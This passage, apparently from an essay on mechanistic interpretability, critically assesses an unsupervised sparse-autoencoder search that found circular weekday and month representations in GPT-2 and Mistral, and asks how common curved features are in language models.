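Unsupervised methods have a different weakness, which Jake Mendel describes in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. He imagines a space in which sentences with similar meanings lie close together. A sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and other boats. The space would contain clusters, but only as a by-product of being organised by meaning. If training a sparse autoencoder resembles clustering, it may return groups that reflect the text but are not the units the model computes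 with.

Addressing this worry requires interventions. Engels and colleagues report an intervention in a plane found by clustering for only one case, Mistral's weekdays. They did not test the month circle from Mistral's clusters this way. They also did not test any of the GPT-2 circles, because GPT-2 cannot do the calendar tasks.

People used the token names to decide which plots were interesting. This cannot change where the points lie, but it makes the method depend on someone recognising what a plot shows. The researchers' judgement also influenced the method itself, because they kept cosine similarity after grouping by co-activation produced nothing interesting.

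The paper's pseudocode replaces the person with a statistical test of each cluster. In practice, the test only gave high ranks to clusters the researchers had already chosen by eye. Fully automatic discovery would have required a fixed cutoff and a commitment to report every cluster above it.

The reliance on manual inspection matters more for larger dictionaries. A dictionary of 10 million latents, the size Gurnee and colleagues used, would contain 400,000 clusters if each had 25 latents, as in GPT-2. At 30 seconds per cluster, one person would need more than 3,000 hours to look at them all.

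### What luck could and could not produce

People selected a few plots out of thousands, so we should check how likely a calendar circle is to appear by chance. Seven days can go around a ring in 360 orders (7!/14, counting rotations and mirror images as the same order). If a model arranged the days at random, any one plot would have a 1 in 360 chance of showing them in calendar order. For each GPT-2 cluster, the researchers plotted the first four principal components in pairs, which gives six plots. The chance that at least one of the weekday cluster's plots would show calendar order is therefore at most 6 in 360, or 1 in 60.

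A 1-in-60 coincidence would not be very surprising in a search this large, particularly since someone could also have noticed other familiar lists. The order of the months is much harder to explain as a coincidence, because twelve names have almost 20 million possible orders. Even if all 500 GPT-2 clusters had contained a list of twelve names, the chance of finding any list in the right order by accident across 3,000 plots would be less than 1 in 6,000.

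So the order is not luck, but this calculation doesn't show whether the ring closes. Points on a horseshoe can also be in the right order, and the "circle" of twentieth-century years later turned out to be an open curve. The days sit roughly at the corners of a heptagon, with Sunday next to Monday, which is evidence that the weekday ring does close.

Chance could still have affected which features the researchers noticed and how many they found. Both depended on where they looked and what they were prepared to see.

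### What the researchers expected

Engels and colleagues had circles in mind. They modelled their artificial test data on the circles that small networks learn for modular addition, and they write that success on these data encouraged them to apply the method to real models. They describe the method's last step as looking for known shapes, and give circles as the example.

It is less clear whether the researchers also expected to find days and months. Nothing in the procedure refers to either, although someone looking for a counterpart to modular addition in ordinary language would probably think of weekdays early on. Some of the findings did not follow from the idea of modular addition, including clusters for amounts of money and for opposites such as left and right, and the position of "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. The researchers seem to have had a hypothesis about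 the features' shape, but perhaps not about what they would represent.

In the Apollo Research post, Mendel suspected a streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. Mendel's reasons were that the circles lie in two dimensions, which makes them very easy to see in a plot, and that researchers already knew about circles from modular addition, so "we were primed to spot this kind of thing".

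Mendel accepted the circles as real, but argued that a search that finds mainly what is easy to see will miss a great deal. Given that some features have meaningful positions, he found it more natural to assume that such structure is everywhere than to believe in "superposition plus an occasional circle".

The reply that a circle is the natural way to represent anything cyclic applies here too. On this view, circles would appear whether or not anyone was looking for them, so the researchers' familiarity with modular addition doesn't explain the result. The helix in GPT-2's position vectors, which nobody designed, is an example.

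This answers the charge of priming well, but it does not address the other half of the objection. Even if circles are common in cyclic domains, they are easier to see than a surface that bends through five dimensions.

If the reply is right, the search should also have found more circles than it did. Clock hours and compass points are cyclic too, but the researchers reported no ring for either. This may be because the cyclic meaning accounts for only a small part of how a model represents these words, since the numbers used for hours have many other uses and "north" is often part of a name. Still, being cyclic was apparently not enough for a feature to show up as a circle in this search.

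Mendel's inference from a few circles to structure everywhere is also uncertain. Given a streetlight effect, a low count is weak evidence about the total, but that does not imply the total is high. He supports the larger claim with two other observations. UMAP maps of decoder directions contain rich patterns, whereas unrelated directions would give a random mess. Larger dictionaries also split one latent into several related ones, which suggests that a latent's position reflects its meaning.

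These observations are good evidence that position carries information, but they don't show that many features are curved. A branching hierarchy of topics could produce both patterns. Mendel doubts that a tree could explain a circle, and he considers it plausible that no general theory exists and that researchers will end up with separate explanations for "this circle, that tetrahedron". In that case, knowing how to find circles would help little with other structures.

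### Whether anyone had predicted the circles

The researchers later narrowed their claim to be first. In the paper's first version, from May 2024, they presented their circles as the first emergent circular representations in a large language model. Read literally, that claim was too broad, because Yedidia had described the helix in GPT-2's position vectors the year before.

In the latest version of their paper, Engels and colleagues claim only that, to their knowledge, they were the first to find "causal circular representations of concepts".

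The words "of concepts" exclude the helix of position vectors. Engels and colleagues add that these vectors are separate from the model's other parameters and depend on how the text is split into tokens. The word "causal" excludes shapes that nobody has shown a model to use, including the U-shaped arrangement of numbers in GPT-2 and the paper's own GPT-2 circles, so the evidence for the claim comes from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

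It is awkward to describe the finding as both unsupervised and new. The unsupervised search produced five calendar shapes in two models, but most of the causal evidence comes from probes fitted with labels. Only the weekday plane at layer 8 of Mistral has both kinds of evidence. That supports the narrower claim that the search found a circle the model uses, but a reader of only the abstract could easily assume that the researchers found all the circles automatically and then showed that the models use them.

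No plot of a weekday or month circle from before May 2024 seems to be widely known. Engels and colleagues list none among the earlier work, and both Mendel and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* credit them with the weekday ring. An older plot would not be very surprising, though, because word vectors computed from word counts already put the months in a ring. Anyone with word vectors in the 2010s could have plotted one without thinking it important.

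Bricken and colleagues had already speculated about curved features, and circles had already been found in models trained on modular addition. Someone who combined the two could have come close to predicting the calendar circles. But nobody seems to have published that prediction, and it could easily have been wrong, since a model might have stored the weekdays as seven separate directions.

### Why the search found so few

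The yields of 0.6% for GPT-2 and 0.1% for Mistral depend on how many clusters the researchers examined, so they do not measure how common curved features are. Both searches found the same two circles, for days and for months, and the GPT-2 search also found the years, which lie on an open curve. Even without the years, GPT-2's yield is four times Mistral's, because the researchers examined a quarter as many clusters in GPT-2.

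The number of clusters is also partly arbitrary. If the researchers had split the GPT-2 latents into twice as many clusters and looked at twice as many plots, they might have found the same circles and reported half the rate. For circles, it would be more useful to compare the number found with the number of cyclic concepts that have common one-word names. English has only a handful of these, so finding two in each model is not such a poor result.

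Engels and colleagues give four possible explanations for the low yield and do not choose between them. People may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters. Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions. The clustering may be too weak to find some features, or there may not be many multidimensional features to find.

Later work makes the first three more plausible. Interpretation is clearly difficult, since the researchers described even the years, one of their three best examples, as a circle.

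There is also good evidence for features with more than two dimensions. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along a curve through six dimensions, and Llama 3.1 8B represents colours on a bowl-shaped surface. Two-dimensional plots of such shapes can mislead even when they look tidy. For example, the corners of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, appear from one angle as two rings of eight points.

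Experiments with artificial shapes show that an autoencoder can scatter one feature over many latents. A later clustering search, which used a different measure of similarity, found groups for temperature and colours in Llama. The 2024 search had not reported these groups in either of its models, but the models and layers differ, so this does not prove that the older method missed anything. A direct comparison would run both methods on the same dictionary and count how many known shapes each recovers.

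None of this rules out the fourth explanation. When Dooms and Gauderis searched with an autoencoder designed for curved features, most of the concepts they inspected still looked linear, although about half had some additional structure. Even if the 2024 search missed many curved features, they could still be far less common than simple directions.

### Whether curved features are everywhere

Eric Michaud, a co-author, told Mendel in a reply that most clusters were not obviously interesting to him, and that interesting geometry "didn't seem ubiquitous" for the models, autoencoders and method used in the search. He added that the models or autoencoders might have been too small, or that PCA plots might hide structure.

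Two years later, Bhalla and colleagues claimed in a section heading of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that manifolds are ubiquitous in language models. Their evidence begins with concepts they chose in advance, rather than with clusters. They plotted texts about continuous quantities, such as temperature, and found curves in Llama.

This is a sensible way to learn how a model represents temperature, but a poor way to learn how common manifolds are. If a set of texts differs mainly in one continuous quantity, and the model responds smoothly to it, the activation vectors will almost inevitably trace some kind of path. It is more informative that the paths bend and sometimes close, which suggests that models often represent continuous quantities along curves. This doesn't show what share of a model's features represent continuous quantities.

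Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope", and they leave open whether real representations meet the strict mathematical definition. They also present their account of activation vectors as sums of points on manifolds as a working model, and do not claim that networks actually follow it.

They also argue, less directly, that curved features would explain several familiar complaints about sparse autoencoders. On this account, two training runs can produce different latents because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. Changing a single latent often works badly because it pushes the activation vector off the curve. Automatic descriptions of single latents are unreliable because each latent covers only a fragment of the feature.

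None of these problems is specific to curved features, although such features would have to be common to cause most of them. Several nearly equivalent dictionaries can also exist for ordinary one-dimensional features, and a latent can be hard to describe simply because it responds to a mixture of unrelated things. The problems are consistent with there being many curved features, but they don't show that there are.

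The researchers' unsupervised search is more relevant because they grouped the latents without first choosing a topic. By this standard, the manifold for scientific uncertainty is a clearer example of discovery than the weekday circle, since the other three groups they name matched concepts they had already studied. However, they did not test whether the model uses this manifold. Four groups show that the method can work, but they are too few to support a claim about most of what a model represents.

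Michaud and Bhalla et al. could both be right, because they were counting different things. Most continuous quantities could lie on curves while most clusters of latents concern names, grammar or code, which have no natural order that a curve could represent. Measuring how common curved features are requires a sample not chosen by topic and a test fixed before anyone looks at the plots. The 2024 search came closer to providing the sample, since it covered about half of the GPT-2 clusters and three quarters of the Mistral ones, but it relied on people to recognise the shapes.
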